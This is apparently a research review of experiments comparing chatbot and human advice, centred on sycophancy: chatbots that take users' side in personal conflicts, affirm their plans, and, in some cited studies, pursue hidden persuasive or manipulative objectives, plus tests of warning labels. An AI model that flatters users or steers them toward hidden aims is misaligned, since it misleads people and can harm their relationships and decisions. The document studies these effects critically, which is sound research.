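The two best-known findings about advice from machines are older than chatbots and seem to contradict each other. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let people bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, for example about how well business students would do. People who had seen how the model performed were less willing to bet on it, even though it had made smaller errors than the human forecaster, which the researchers called algorithm aversion. In 2019 Logg, Minson and Moore reported algorithm appreciation, in which people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people.

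Dietvorst's and Logg's findings can both be true, since Dietvorst's participants had seen the model make mistakes, while Logg's generally knew nothing about the algorithm's record. The subject matters too. Castelo and colleagues found in 2019 that people resist algorithms more on subjective questions than objective ones.

Difficulty also affects how much weight people give an algorithm's advice compared with a crowd's. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, asked people how many faces were in a photograph of a crowd. They told participants that the same advice came either from an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or from the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the first experiment, the algorithm's advice got about 0.11 more weight, and the gap grew by about 0.04 on difficult photographs. In the second, the algorithm's advice had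 a clear advantage only on difficult photographs. When the advice was twice the true number, people gave it less weight whatever the source, but the drop was slightly larger for the algorithm (0.14 against 0.11).

Bogert, Lauharatanahirun and Schecter (2022), in *Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task*, tested advice on a task less mechanical than counting. They gave 154 people puzzles that asked for one word connecting several others. People changed their answers in 31 per cent of cases after advice from an algorithm and 18 per cent after advice from other people. The algorithm group also ended up with fewer right answers, 67 per cent against 80, which the paper presents as a drawback of algorithmic advice.

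The paper's counts point to a smaller effect. They imply that the algorithm group got only about 59 per cent of the puzzles right before seeing any advice, compared with 73 per cent in the other group. Both groups then improved by about seven points, so the advice didn't cause the difference in accuracy. People who start with a wrong answer have more reason to change it. People changed about 68 per cent of their wrong first answers after algorithmic advice and 60 per cent after advice from other people. The odds of changing were still higher in the algorithm group in a statistical model that accounted for the first answer, so the label probably mattered, but less than the figures of 31 and 18 suggest.

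### AI-written news and exam questions

In Fu and Hanaki's main experiment, 87 students each judged 30 articles. Some saw GPT-4's answers as advice, and others saw the first answers of fellow students. The average weight students gave to the advice was 0.592 when it came from GPT-4 and 0.326 when it came from fellow students.

Accuracy hardly justified the difference in weight. On a scale where 100 is perfect, ChatGPT's advice scored 72.1 and the students' advice 71.9. The students' own first answers scored about 71, so moving roughly halfway towards the advice would have been reasonable with either source. By that rough standard, they moved a little too far towards ChatGPT's advice and much too little towards other students' advice. Undervaluing fellow students accounted for about two thirds of the difference in weight.

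In 2025 the researchers ran the task again with 133 new students and added advice from academic linguists. The students gave the most weight to the linguists' answers (0.551), followed by ChatGPT's (0.505) and those of students from earlier sessions (0.322), even though the linguists' answers were slightly less accurate than the other advice. ChatGPT's weight was lower than in the earlier sessions, although the new students used it more often in daily life.

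Some of the gap may come from differences between the answers, since each source gave its own. People may also expect an AI to be unusually good at recognising AI-written text. Fu and Hanaki cite another study, by Zheng and colleagues, in which people estimating numbers did not generally rely on AI more than on peers.

In *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, Zhang (2023) gave 118 Berkeley students suggestions from a GPT-3.5 model as they answered multiple-choice questions on 25 subjects. Zhang told some students that the adviser was an "AI chatbot" and others that the same advice came from an "expert", expecting the chatbot to get more weight. When the advice came without an explanation, students gave it a weight of about 0.33 under the chatbot label and 0.30 under the expert label, which is not a significant difference. The margin of error for the difference ran from 0.14 in the chatbot's favour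 to 0.09 in the expert's, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

The adviser's record mattered more than what it was called. Students saw the correct answer after every question, and Zhang used this feedback to estimate how accurate they had reason to think the adviser was. For every 10-point rise in that estimate, students gave the chatbot's advice about 0.06 more weight and the expert's about 0.05 more. The man gets no such feedback, so he has to rely on his general impression of how clever the chatbot is.

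In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 Americans which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, then showed them an earlier participant's choice and said it was ChatGPT's. When that choice contradicted their own, people switched 58 per cent of the time, and they ended up no more accurate than before. People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took more of the advice, while those who thought it more capable of feelings took slightly less.

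This fits version B of the multiplier hypothesis, in which people who see the AI as more authoritative follow its advice more closely. About half the participants gave their ratings before seeing any advice, which helps with the timing problem, but the main analysis combined them with those who gave theirs afterwards. The experiment also had no human adviser for comparison.

### Deferring or being convinced

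Moral dilemmas are closer to the man's situation because people can't check the advice against an answer key. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested everyday dilemmas in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. In one, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds an online buyer who will pay $300. GPT-4o wrote short passages of advice for each side, and the researchers attributed them either to ChatGPT or to a philosopher with a PhD. Participants marked what the person should do on a 100-point slider.

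People who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than people who read generous advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT and, when the advice was generous, as more trustworthy. But whether the advice was labelled as the philosopher's or ChatGPT's made no significant difference to how much it affected their answers. The test was fairly weak, with only 189 participants. Based on the published statistics, the advice's effect could have been about 10 points larger or smaller under one label than the other, which is nearly as big as the effect itself.

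A second experiment, with 490 people, is more informative. Participants first asked questions of a system called AdviceAI, which gave some people sensible answers and others nonsense. For example, it recommended daily interpretive dance to a participant who asked about teammates not doing their share. AdviceAI then gave everyone sensible advice about a dilemma they had already judged. People who had seen the nonsense trusted AdviceAI much less, but the advice shifted their judgments just as much. The results rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a drop of more than about a fifth in the advice's influence.

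That counts against version C, the claim that an AI loses influence when people think less of it. But people could see that the last piece of advice, unlike the earlier nonsense, was sensible, and it partly restored AdviceAI's reputation.

Landes and colleagues ran a third experiment to find out why the advice worked. People might have deferred to AdviceAI, changing their minds because it recommended something, or they might have been convinced after considering its reasons and finding them good. If they were convinced, the advice should work less well without reasons. The researchers therefore had AdviceAI recommend the selfish option to 663 people in one of three ways. Some people got good reasons, some got only a neutral summary of the dilemma with no reasons, and the rest got absurd reasons, such as that laptops can become sentient and may feel unappreciated if sold too cheaply.

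The recommendation without reasons made answers about 7 points more selfish, and adding good reasons didn't increase the effect. The absurd reasons made answers about 7 points more generous. Landes and colleagues conclude that people go along with a recommendation unless something about it looks wrong. They cite a similar finding by Krügel and colleagues that adding a justification didn't make advice about a life-and-death dilemma more persuasive.

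However, the bare recommendation may have included a reason, since the summary mentioned the extra $100, and that could have convinced readers. Even so, adding four sentences of good argument had no measurable effect. If agreement works the same way, a plain "yes, that was undue pressure" might influence the man as much as a detailed explanation. He would hold back only if he noticed something wrong with the reply, which is unlikely when the reply repeats his own story.

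### Advice about people's own lives

People say they prefer to get personal advice from a human. In *Me vs. the machine?* (Osborne and Bailey, 2025), people rated their preference on a scale from 0 (AI) to 100 (human) for ten topics. Technology scored 46 and relationships scored 81, the highest. In a later experiment, participants read the same ChatGPT-written dating advice, labelled as coming from either ChatGPT or another online worker. When it was labelled as ChatGPT's, people rated the advice as less effective, lower in quality and less authentic, and they were less inclined to recommend following it (*d* = 0.33). Yet ChatGPT's advice had scored higher than advice actually written by online workers when raters didn't know the source.

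*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared GPT-4's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in the New York Times. Before seeing any advice, people preferred a human expert to an AI 72.6 per cent of the time. A second group read both replies with truthful labels and chose Appiah's 53.2 per cent of the time. A third group read them without labels and chose his 46.3 per cent of the time.

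The drop from 72.6 to 53.2 per cent doesn't necessarily show that people lose their prejudice once they see what the AI can do, because the two groups answered different questions. The first group said whom they would rather hear from and the second said which reply was more useful, and someone could reasonably answer those questions differently. The second and third groups answered the same question, and comparing them suggests that the labels added about seven percentage points to Appiah's share.

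Fewer studies compare chatbots with a forum. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used posts from a Reddit community for people struggling with self-discipline. Teachers, counsellors and others with experience giving advice compared the most popular replies with replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5, without knowing the source, and ranked the AI replies higher. But they were judging advice to someone else, and the study didn't measure whether the advice would have changed what that person did.

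Two papers on financial advice use the forum only as a label. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) describes an experiment with the labels AI, Expert and Online Community, which the researchers sometimes attached to the wrong advice. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) reports that people thought better of AI-written advice with an Expert label than with no label (*d* = 0.47 for overall quality).

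All these studies measure opinions of advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) examined whether people act on it. People in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent said they had followed its advice. Among those given the highest-stakes advice, the figure was still above 60 per cent.

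That result may overstate the chatbot's influence, because 59.5 per cent of a control group who had only chatted about hobbies also said they had followed its advice. Some people may have overestimated how closely they followed the advice, and some suggestions may have been easy to follow. The study also had no human advisers, so the man's friend might have had just as much influence.

Luettgau and colleagues found no sign that people followed advice more when the chatbot had been more sycophantic overall, although an exploratory analysis linked flattery to following the advice. People were also more likely to follow advice that surprised them. Agreement is among the least surprising kinds of advice, so these figures may not apply to it.

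### A live conversation with a stranger

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) included human advisers. Participants had a chance of winning £97 and decided in advance how much of it they would give to a malaria charity. Before the final decision, some discussed it in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it in a live chat with another participant, and a third group got no advice.

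The chatbot affirmed people's plans in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for the human advisers. People rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy (*d* = 0.92) and its advice as more convincing. But average donations did not differ significantly between people who talked to the chatbot (£25.80), people who talked to a person (£28.30) and people who got no advice (£30.40). Only 64 per cent of the people who had talked to a human believed they had, but leaving out the doubters didn't change the donation result.

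The chatbot also seems to have adjusted its advice to the person. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave everything to charity all 20 times. But when it suggested an amount in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90.

The similar donations don't show that a chatbot's agreement is harmless, because the chatbot could have made people much surer of the amount they had already named.

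Earlier experiments with one-way advice had mixed results. According to Maier and colleagues, Leib and colleagues found in 2024 that advice encouraging dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether it came from an AI or a person. Such advice is fairly close to agreement, because it endorses something people may already want to do. But Babin and Chauhan found that human advice made people more generous than AI advice did.

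### The same argument under a different name

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) measured how far messages written by GPT-4o moved the opinions of 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and was told that it was written by an expert AI model, that it was written by a human policy expert, or nothing about who wrote it.

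On average, the messages increased support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The increase was 1.04 points smaller with the AI label than with the human one, but this difference was not significant (95 per cent confidence interval from 2.89 points smaller to 0.80 points larger). If the AI label made the messages more persuasive at all, it therefore added less than a tenth of their total effect. Older participants were somewhat less persuaded when they thought an AI had written the message.

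This is the most precise evidence against version A, the claim that the same words move people more when they come from an AI. But the human author was also an expert, so the experiment can't show whether an AI would persuade people more than an ordinary friend would. Gallegos and colleagues also chose policies on which few people have firm opinions, whereas the man has a firm opinion about his sister.

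Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested more firmly held opinions. Each of their 955 participants described a conspiracy theory they believed or another belief that most experts reject, and GPT-4o argued against it over two rounds of chat. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that it was an expert. Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other beliefs, and whether participants were told "AI" or "expert" made no significant difference.

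In their comments afterwards, 45 per cent of the people told they were dealing with an "expert" clearly described the expert as a person, while 21 per cent suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI made no difference to the results.

Boissin and colleagues infer that it is the facts and evidence that persuade people, which is hard to reconcile with Landes and colleagues' finding that good reasons add nothing. Neither experiment resolves the conflict. Boissin and colleagues varied the source but always supplied evidence, so their inference rests partly on earlier studies. Landes and colleagues did vary the reasons, but they asked what someone ought to do, and facts are less likely to decide such questions. The man's belief about his sister is about a matter of fact, but a chatbot that agrees with him has no facts beyond the ones he gave it.

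Other studies suggest that a message can be less persuasive when people think it comes from an AI. Boissin and colleagues mention a working paper by Goel and colleagues in which AI-written corrections of false beliefs worked better when attributed to a human expert. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) state in their paper's title that chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs "not because of but despite being perceived as ...". A 2023 meta-analysis, however, found no consistent advantage for either humans or AI.

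Doubts about a chatbot's impartiality may matter more than the AI label. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when they saw it as politically biased. This result supports version C, whereas Landes and colleagues' experiment with the nonsensical AdviceAI counted against it.

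One possible explanation is that readers can spot nonsense in the advice itself, without knowing the adviser's record. Bias is harder to see, because a biased adviser can say only true and sensible things and leave out the rest, so information about the source is more useful. Sycophancy is also hard to see in a single reply, so a warning about it might work more like the suspicion of political bias than like the interpretive dance. No experiment here has tested that.

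### Trust and influence come apart

The table lists the studies that compared a chatbot with another source, or the same text under different labels. A dash means the study's main comparison didn't cover that outcome.

| Task | Study | Compared with | Trust, preference or rating | Measured influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting AI-written news | Fu and Hanaki | Fellow students | – | Higher for AI (0.59 against 0.33) |
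| Spotting AI-written news, 2025 | Fu and Hanaki | Linguists | – | Slightly higher for experts (0.55 against 0.51) |
| Exam questions | Zhang | "Expert" label | – | No significant difference |
| Everyday moral dilemmas | Landes and colleagues | Philosopher label | Human rated more reliable | No significant difference |
| Donating to charity | Maier and colleagues | Stranger in a live chat | AI rated more trustworthy | No significant difference |
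| Opinions on policies | Gallegos and colleagues | Policy expert label | No significant difference in rated accuracy | No significant difference |
| Conspiracy and similar beliefs | Boissin and colleagues | "Expert" label | – | No significant difference |
| Dating advice | Osborne and Bailey | Online worker label | Higher with the human label | – |
| Readers' ethical dilemmas | Meincke and colleagues | Newspaper columnist | 53% chose the human's reply with labels, 46% without | – |
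| Self-discipline | Kumar and colleagues | Popular forum replies, source hidden | AI ranked higher | – |
| Financial advice | *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* | AI text with an expert label or none | Higher with the expert label | – |

What people say about a source is a poor guide to its influence on them, which they may understate or overstate. Landes and colleagues' participants thought more highly of the human but were swayed about as much by the AI. In Maier and colleagues' study, participants thought much more highly of the AI, but it made no detectable difference to what they gave. So people who say in a survey that they would never take relationship advice from a machine might still take it, and people who rate a chatbot as highly trustworthy might not change their minds because of it.

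Part of the reason may be that the two measures involve different tasks. People rating an adviser think about what sort of source it is, while people reading four sensible sentences about a laptop may think mostly about the laptop.

A chatbot's advantage is clearest over fellow students, on a task with a right answer. People give chatbots and experts roughly equal weight. The comparison with students may not apply to the man's friend, who isn't an expert either, because the friend knows the family and people say they least want a machine's advice about relationships.

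### Strangers instead of friends

None of these experiments used a real friend. The human advisers were anonymous students, online workers, strangers in a chat window, or experts the participants had never met. Kumar and colleagues used real forum replies but showed them to outside raters instead of the people who had asked.

Strangers and experts have no particular reason to take the participant's side, so a chatbot gains little over them by seeming impartial. It could gain more over a friend, who does have a reason. Suppose the man is undecided, and thinks his friend would back him 95 per cent of the time if he were right and 80 per cent of the time if he were wrong. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19, so his friend's agreement should take him from 50 to 54 per cent. If he assumes a ratio of 3 for the chatbot, as in the earlier example, the same words from the chatbot take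 him to 75 per cent. Authority could therefore make a chatbot's agreement much more persuasive than a loyal friend's, even if it makes it no more persuasive than a stranger's. The friend's agreement could also count for more than the chatbot's, since the friend has met the sister and may know something the chatbot doesn't.

Most of the experiments also tested advice that gave people a reason to change their answer, and some discarded the cases of agreement. Fu and Hanaki dropped 116 of the 2,610 answers in their main experiment because the advice matched the student's first answer, which made it impossible to calculate how much weight the student gave it. In Colombatto and colleagues' experiment, the supposed ChatGPT agreed with people on about 61 per cent of questions, but the task recorded only whether they switched answers, not whether they became more confident. One exception is the experiment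 in which Cheng and colleagues labelled replies that took the participant's side as coming from an AI or a human.

Researchers could use Zhang's method to measure agreement more often. Students gave a probability for each possible answer, and Zhang calculated how far they moved towards complete certainty in the adviser's choice. If a student is 60 per cent sure of an answer, hears the adviser give the same one and becomes 80 per cent sure, the student has given the advice a weight of (80 − 60) ÷ (100 − 60) = 0.5. Zhang's main analysis combined such cases with disagreements, but researchers could separate them in a new study. They could also recruit pairs of friends, ask one of each pair about a real quarrel, and show that person a supportive message. The message would come either from the friend, who would have agreed to send it, or from a chatbot, with the same wording in both cases.

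## Does seeming objective make a chatbot's agreement more harmful?

Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments, numbered 2a, 2b and 3, on what happens when an adviser takes someone's side in a quarrel.

In Studies 2a and 2b, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from r/AmITheAsshole. In each case, the forum had blamed the poster, but GPT-4o had sided with them. Participants read one reply, which either endorsed what they had done or agreed with the forum, and wrote a message to the other person. They then rated how much they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, on scales from 1 to 7.

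In Study 3, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers made one version of the chatbot supportive and another critical. The supportive version endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models did. The researchers asked for fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing anyone.

The table shows the effect of agreement compared with criticism, in points on the seven-point scales, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. The average ratings are approximations calculated from the published differences and percentages.

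| Experiment | People | In the right, after criticism | In the right, after agreement | Effect on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a: imagined dispute, two styles | 804 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| 2b: imagined dispute, two labels | 801 | 3.6 | 5.1 | 1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| 3: real dispute, live chat | 800 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

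The messages participants wrote fit their ratings. Seventy-five per cent of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read agreement.

People who received agreement gave themselves about the same rating in all three experiments, between 5.1 and 5.3. The effect was smaller in Study 3 because people there rated themselves higher after criticism. They may have been surer of themselves to begin with, so this doesn't show that criticism influenced them less. The experiments had no neutral reply for comparison and collected ratings only after the conversation, so we can't tell where participants started. In Study 3, nearly all of the difference between the groups would be due to the critical chatbot if a typical participant started at 5, but to the supportive one if they started at 4.2.

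Study 2a also varied whether the reply's style was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Style made no significant difference to how right people felt, to their willingness to repair the relationship, or to the effect of agreement on either. It did seem to affect moral trust, which is belief in the adviser's integrity. Agreement raised moral trust by about 0.6 points in the neutral style but, by the study's estimates, hardly at all in the warm style. The interval for that difference only just excludes zero, but the result resembles Sun and Wang's finding that agreement looks more authentic without compliments.

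### The same reply from a person

Study 2b most directly tests version A, the claim that the same agreement influences people more when it comes from an AI. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that another person had written the neutral-style replies from Study 2a and told others that an AI had.

When the adviser was labeled a person, participants rated it 0.56 points higher on performance trust (belief in the adviser's capability), 1.09 points higher on moral trust, and 0.64 points higher on the quality of its reply. They were also more likely to want that adviser's help again. But the label didn't significantly affect how right they felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship, and it didn't significantly change the effect of agreement.

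Cheng and colleagues conclude that people are equally susceptible to agreement whatever its source, a slightly stronger claim than the data support. Going by the published intervals, the margin of error on the difference between the two labels was about half a point either way. If the AI label had increased the effect of agreement by a quarter, the study could easily have missed it.

The best guess is still that there was hardly any difference. The estimated effect on feeling in the right was 1.55 points, apparently for the AI label alone, and 1.53 averaged across both labels. Gallegos and colleagues, who tested policy messages on twice as many people, also found that an AI label added little or nothing to persuasion. Version A therefore looks wrong, at least when the AI is compared with a stranger or an expert.

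But neither experiment shows what happens when people think an AI knows better than a person. Participants in Study 2b thought the AI was less capable than a person, so the label lowered its authority, whereas the multiplier hypothesis assumes an AI has more authority than a person.

### People who found the adviser objective

In Study 2b, Cheng and colleagues also asked participants how objective the adviser seemed, and agreement had more effect on those who rated the adviser as more objective. In their regression, with each extra unit of perceived objectivity, the effect of agreement on feeling in the right was 0.72 points larger, and willingness to repair fell by a further 0.52 points. Both figures are about half the size of the overall effects, so the association is strong. It is the main evidence for the article's statement that people's faith in the objectivity of machines makes sycophancy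 more dangerous.

Version B predicts this result, but participants rated the adviser after reading its verdict, and liking the verdict may have made its source seem objective. That alone can produce the association. Suppose the replies have no effect on anyone. Half the participants think they were in the right and rate themselves 6, and the other half rate themselves 2. They all call the adviser objective if its verdict matches their own opinion and biased if it doesn't. Their average ratings are then:

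| | Called the adviser objective | Called the adviser biased |
|---|---|---|
| Read agreement | 6 | 2 |
| Read criticism | 2 | 6 |

People who read agreement rate themselves four points higher than those who read criticism among participants who called the adviser objective, and four points lower among those who called it biased. A regression on these figures would make perceived objectivity appear to greatly amplify the effect of agreement, although nobody changed their mind. Real participants are less extreme, but a mild version of the same habit would push both of Cheng and colleagues' estimates in the direction they found.

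There is good evidence that a verdict affects what people think of its source. Cheng and colleagues randomly assigned participants to receive agreement or not, and agreement raised both kinds of trust by 0.4 to 0.7 points in all three experiments. They also note that participants frequently described the supportive chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". But they report in the preprint's appendix that 7 and 8 per cent of written reflections in the two conditions called the AI objective, a difference that is not significant. Agreement may therefore do little to make a chatbot seem more objective on average. The problem in the table remains, because half of each group there calls the adviser objective.

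Study 2a has slightly better evidence for version B. Agreement made people feel more in the right when they had a more positive attitude to AI in general (an extra 0.30 points per unit of attitude), and a general attitude probably depends less on one reply. But a positive attitude could still be a sign of something else, such as being easily persuaded.

The association with perceived objectivity also isn't specific to machines. It was measured across everyone in Study 2b, about half of whom believed that a person had written the reply. It may show only that people listen more to advisers they consider fair, as psychologists have known since the 1950s. For this to make a chatbot more harmful than a friend, people would also have to consider the chatbot fairer. They may well do so, but Study 2b didn't test replies from friends.

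The regression also cannot show whether seeming objective strengthens the effect of agreement or the effect of criticism, because there was no neutral reply to compare them with. If people take criticism more seriously from an adviser they think is fair, that is a benefit of seeming objective.

### Warning people about agreement

Version C is the claim that lowering an AI's perceived authority lowers its influence. Testing it requires an experiment that changes what people think of the chatbot. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports such an experiment, in which 2,610 people each discussed a real conflict with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot was GPT-4o, instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified.

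A quarter of the participants saw no label. The rest saw one of three banners above the chat for the whole conversation. The basic banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The sycophancy warning added that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The strongest banner also mentioned harm to people's relationships and well-being.

The table compares each banner with no label, in standard deviations. A banner helped if it reduced people's feeling of being in the right (a negative number) or increased their willingness to repair (a positive number).

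| | Basic AI label | Sycophancy warning | Warning that also mentioned harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived objectivity | No significant change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Performance trust | No significant change | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Moral trust | No significant change | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to repair | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

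The basic label had no detectable effect on any outcome, probably because people already know they are talking to a machine. In an experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), at least 98 per cent of participants correctly said they had talked to an AI, even in the group with no label. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. These experiments suggest the requirement will do little about sycophancy.

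The two explicit warnings made people think slightly less of the chatbot, but did not significantly change how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between how people perceive the chatbot and how much it influences them, and that warnings may give people a false sense of protection.

Other researchers have found similar results. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, Marvel and Ju (2026) found that warning labels did not stop sycophantic chatbots from making people overconfident in political discussions. Ye, Kraut and Rathje (2026) found that six interventions, pooled together, lowered perceived objectivity (*g* = −0.23) but hardly changed attitudes (*g* = −0.04).

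A warning may have a useful effect even if the result isn't significant. Ibrahim and colleagues decided in advance to count a warning as ineffective only if the confidence interval ruled out an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. They tested two explicit warnings on two outcomes, and only the effect of the strongest warning on willingness to repair meets that standard. For feeling in the right, both warnings' intervals extend to an improvement of about 0.2. Their estimates are also almost identical, and combining them gives a reduction of about 0.085 standard deviations, with an interval from slightly below zero to roughly 0.18.

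The published interval for Study 3 implies that the gap between agreement and criticism was about 0.63 standard deviations for feeling in the right and 0.26 for willingness to repair. On that basis, the warnings removed perhaps an eighth of the gap in feeling in the right, and at most about a third. The sycophancy warning could have removed anywhere from none to two thirds of the gap in willingness to repair. A developer can reasonably conclude that a warning banner is not enough to protect a user from a chatbot that always takes his side. The experiment provides much less evidence about whether perceived objectivity affects a chatbot's influence.

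### What a small change in perception could do

The warnings lowered perceived objectivity by only 0.11 standard deviations. If they work by making the chatbot seem less objective, the change we should expect in how right people feel is:

expected change = change in perceived objectivity × effect of perceived objectivity on feeling in the right

If version B's association is entirely causal, and one standard deviation of perceived objectivity widens the 0.63 gap by half, then each standard deviation adds about 0.32 to the gap. Lowering perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations should then lower the feeling of being in the right by 0.11 × 0.32, or about 0.035 standard deviations. That is less than 0.06 points on the seven-point scale, as if one participant in 18 had answered one point lower.

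The table shows how many people a study would need for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change, if perceived objectivity had this effect. The last row assumes a much larger change in perception.

| Fall in perceived objectivity | Expected fall in feeling in the right | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 (the warning labels) | 0.035 | About 13,000 |
| 0.23 (the six pooled interventions) | 0.07 | About 3,000 |
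| 0.80 | 0.25 | About 250 |

Even with about 650 people in each group, Ibrahim and colleagues would probably have missed a far stronger link between how objective the chatbot seemed and how strongly people felt they were in the right. If a one standard deviation increase in perceived objectivity raised that feeling by a full standard deviation, the warnings would have changed it by 0.11 standard deviations, which is less than the 0.15 the study was designed to detect.

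We can also estimate the link by dividing the change in the outcome by the change in perceived objectivity, provided that the warning works only by changing perceived objectivity. For the sycophancy warning, this gives 0.08 ÷ 0.11, or about 0.7, more than double the 0.32 assumed above. But given the interval for the outcome, the link could be anywhere from −0.3 to 1.7. That range includes both no link and a link stronger than anyone would expect, so the result fits version C as well as it fits the opposite. The pooled figures from Ye, Kraut and Rathje give 0.04 ÷ 0.23, or about 0.17, which suggests a weaker link than the one assumed, though their outcome is attitudes rather than feeling in the right.

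Measurement error may make the shift look smaller than it was. Ibrahim and colleagues measured objectivity with a single question, and random error in the answers shrinks a standardised effect. If half the variation in the answers were random error, the true shift would be about 0.16 instead of 0.11, which is still small.

Study 2b produced a larger change in people's opinion of the adviser. Judging by the published intervals, its AI label lowered performance trust by about a third of a standard deviation and moral trust by about half, without visibly weakening the effect of agreement. This is better evidence against version C than the warnings provide. But if trust mattered as much as we have assumed objectivity does, a drop of half a standard deviation would reduce the effect of agreement by about 0.4 points, which is just within that experiment's margin of error. The AI label may also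 have made the adviser seem more objective but less trustworthy, and the two changes could have cancelled out.

A stronger test would need to change people's view of the chatbot much more. Researchers could show participants that when the chatbot heard each side of somebody else's quarrel separately, it agreed with whoever was telling the story. The quarrel has to be somebody else's because the sister's account of the will would also give the man new information. Participants would rate how objective they expected the chatbot to be before it answered them, and how far they thought they were in the right both before and after its answer.

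If the demonstration lowered perceived objectivity by 0.8 standard deviations, about 250 people in each of two groups would be enough to test whether it made a supportive reply less influential. To test whether it reduces the influence of the chatbot's agreement in particular, and not of everything the chatbot says, researchers would also need two groups who receive a neutral reply, with about 500 people in each of the four groups.

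### Was there anything for a warning to undo?

Warnings have worked well in experiments where a chatbot tries to change people's minds. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a chatbot instructed to shift their views. Some first read a short paragraph explaining that AI models can be prompted to persuade and may present one side of an issue. The warning cut the change in their attitudes by 48 per cent (interval 37 to 60 per cent). Also telling people which way the chatbot would argue made no clear further difference.

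Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested a more specific disclosure on 1,500 people in the UK. Their chatbot moved people's attitudes to a policy by 12.6 points out of 100 when there was no label, and by 13.1 points when a label identified it as an AI. When participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its aim, the shift fell to 6.3 points. These participants also rated the conversation as more manipulative and argued back more.

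The largest effect comes from *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), in which 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. For some participants, the interface labelled the manipulative tactics in the chatbot's replies, highlighted the wording and showed whose interests it might serve. These participants' beliefs moved 78 per cent less towards the hidden objective, and they rated the chatbot's ethics and reliability about 0.8 standard deviations lower. The lower ratings may not be what protected them, because seeing what was wrong with the replies could have done so directly.

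These results show that a warning can reduce a chatbot's influence, but they don't show that perceived authority is the reason. Orchinik and Rand's warning reduced influence but had no significant effect on people's trust in generative AI in general. Ibrahim and colleagues' warnings slightly reduced trust in the chatbot but left its influence about the same.

One possible reason for the difference is that the persuasive chatbots had changed people's attitudes a lot. Orchinik and Rand's chatbot nearly always argued against participants' views, and attitudes shifted by about 8 points when there was no warning. Someone who saw the warning and ignored the chatbot would keep their original attitude, so the researchers would record a large effect of the warning.

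A warning that makes people ignore a chatbot's agreement may have little effect if the agreement would barely have changed their ratings. Suppose participants in the warning-label experiment initially rated themselves 5.1 out of 7, and unlabelled agreement raised that to 5.2, the average in Study 3. A warning that made everybody disregard the chatbot would lower the average rating by 0.1 points, or about 0.06 standard deviations. The two explicit warnings lowered it by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09. If participants started that high, the warnings may have worked about as well as any warning could.

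If participants started at 4.2, agreement moved them a whole point and the warnings undid very little of that. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because all the participants talked to a supportive chatbot and the ratings were again collected only after the conversation. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues found that people became about a point more confident when an AI agreed with their diagnosis, which suggests that agreement has some effect of its own, at least on questions where people have no stake.

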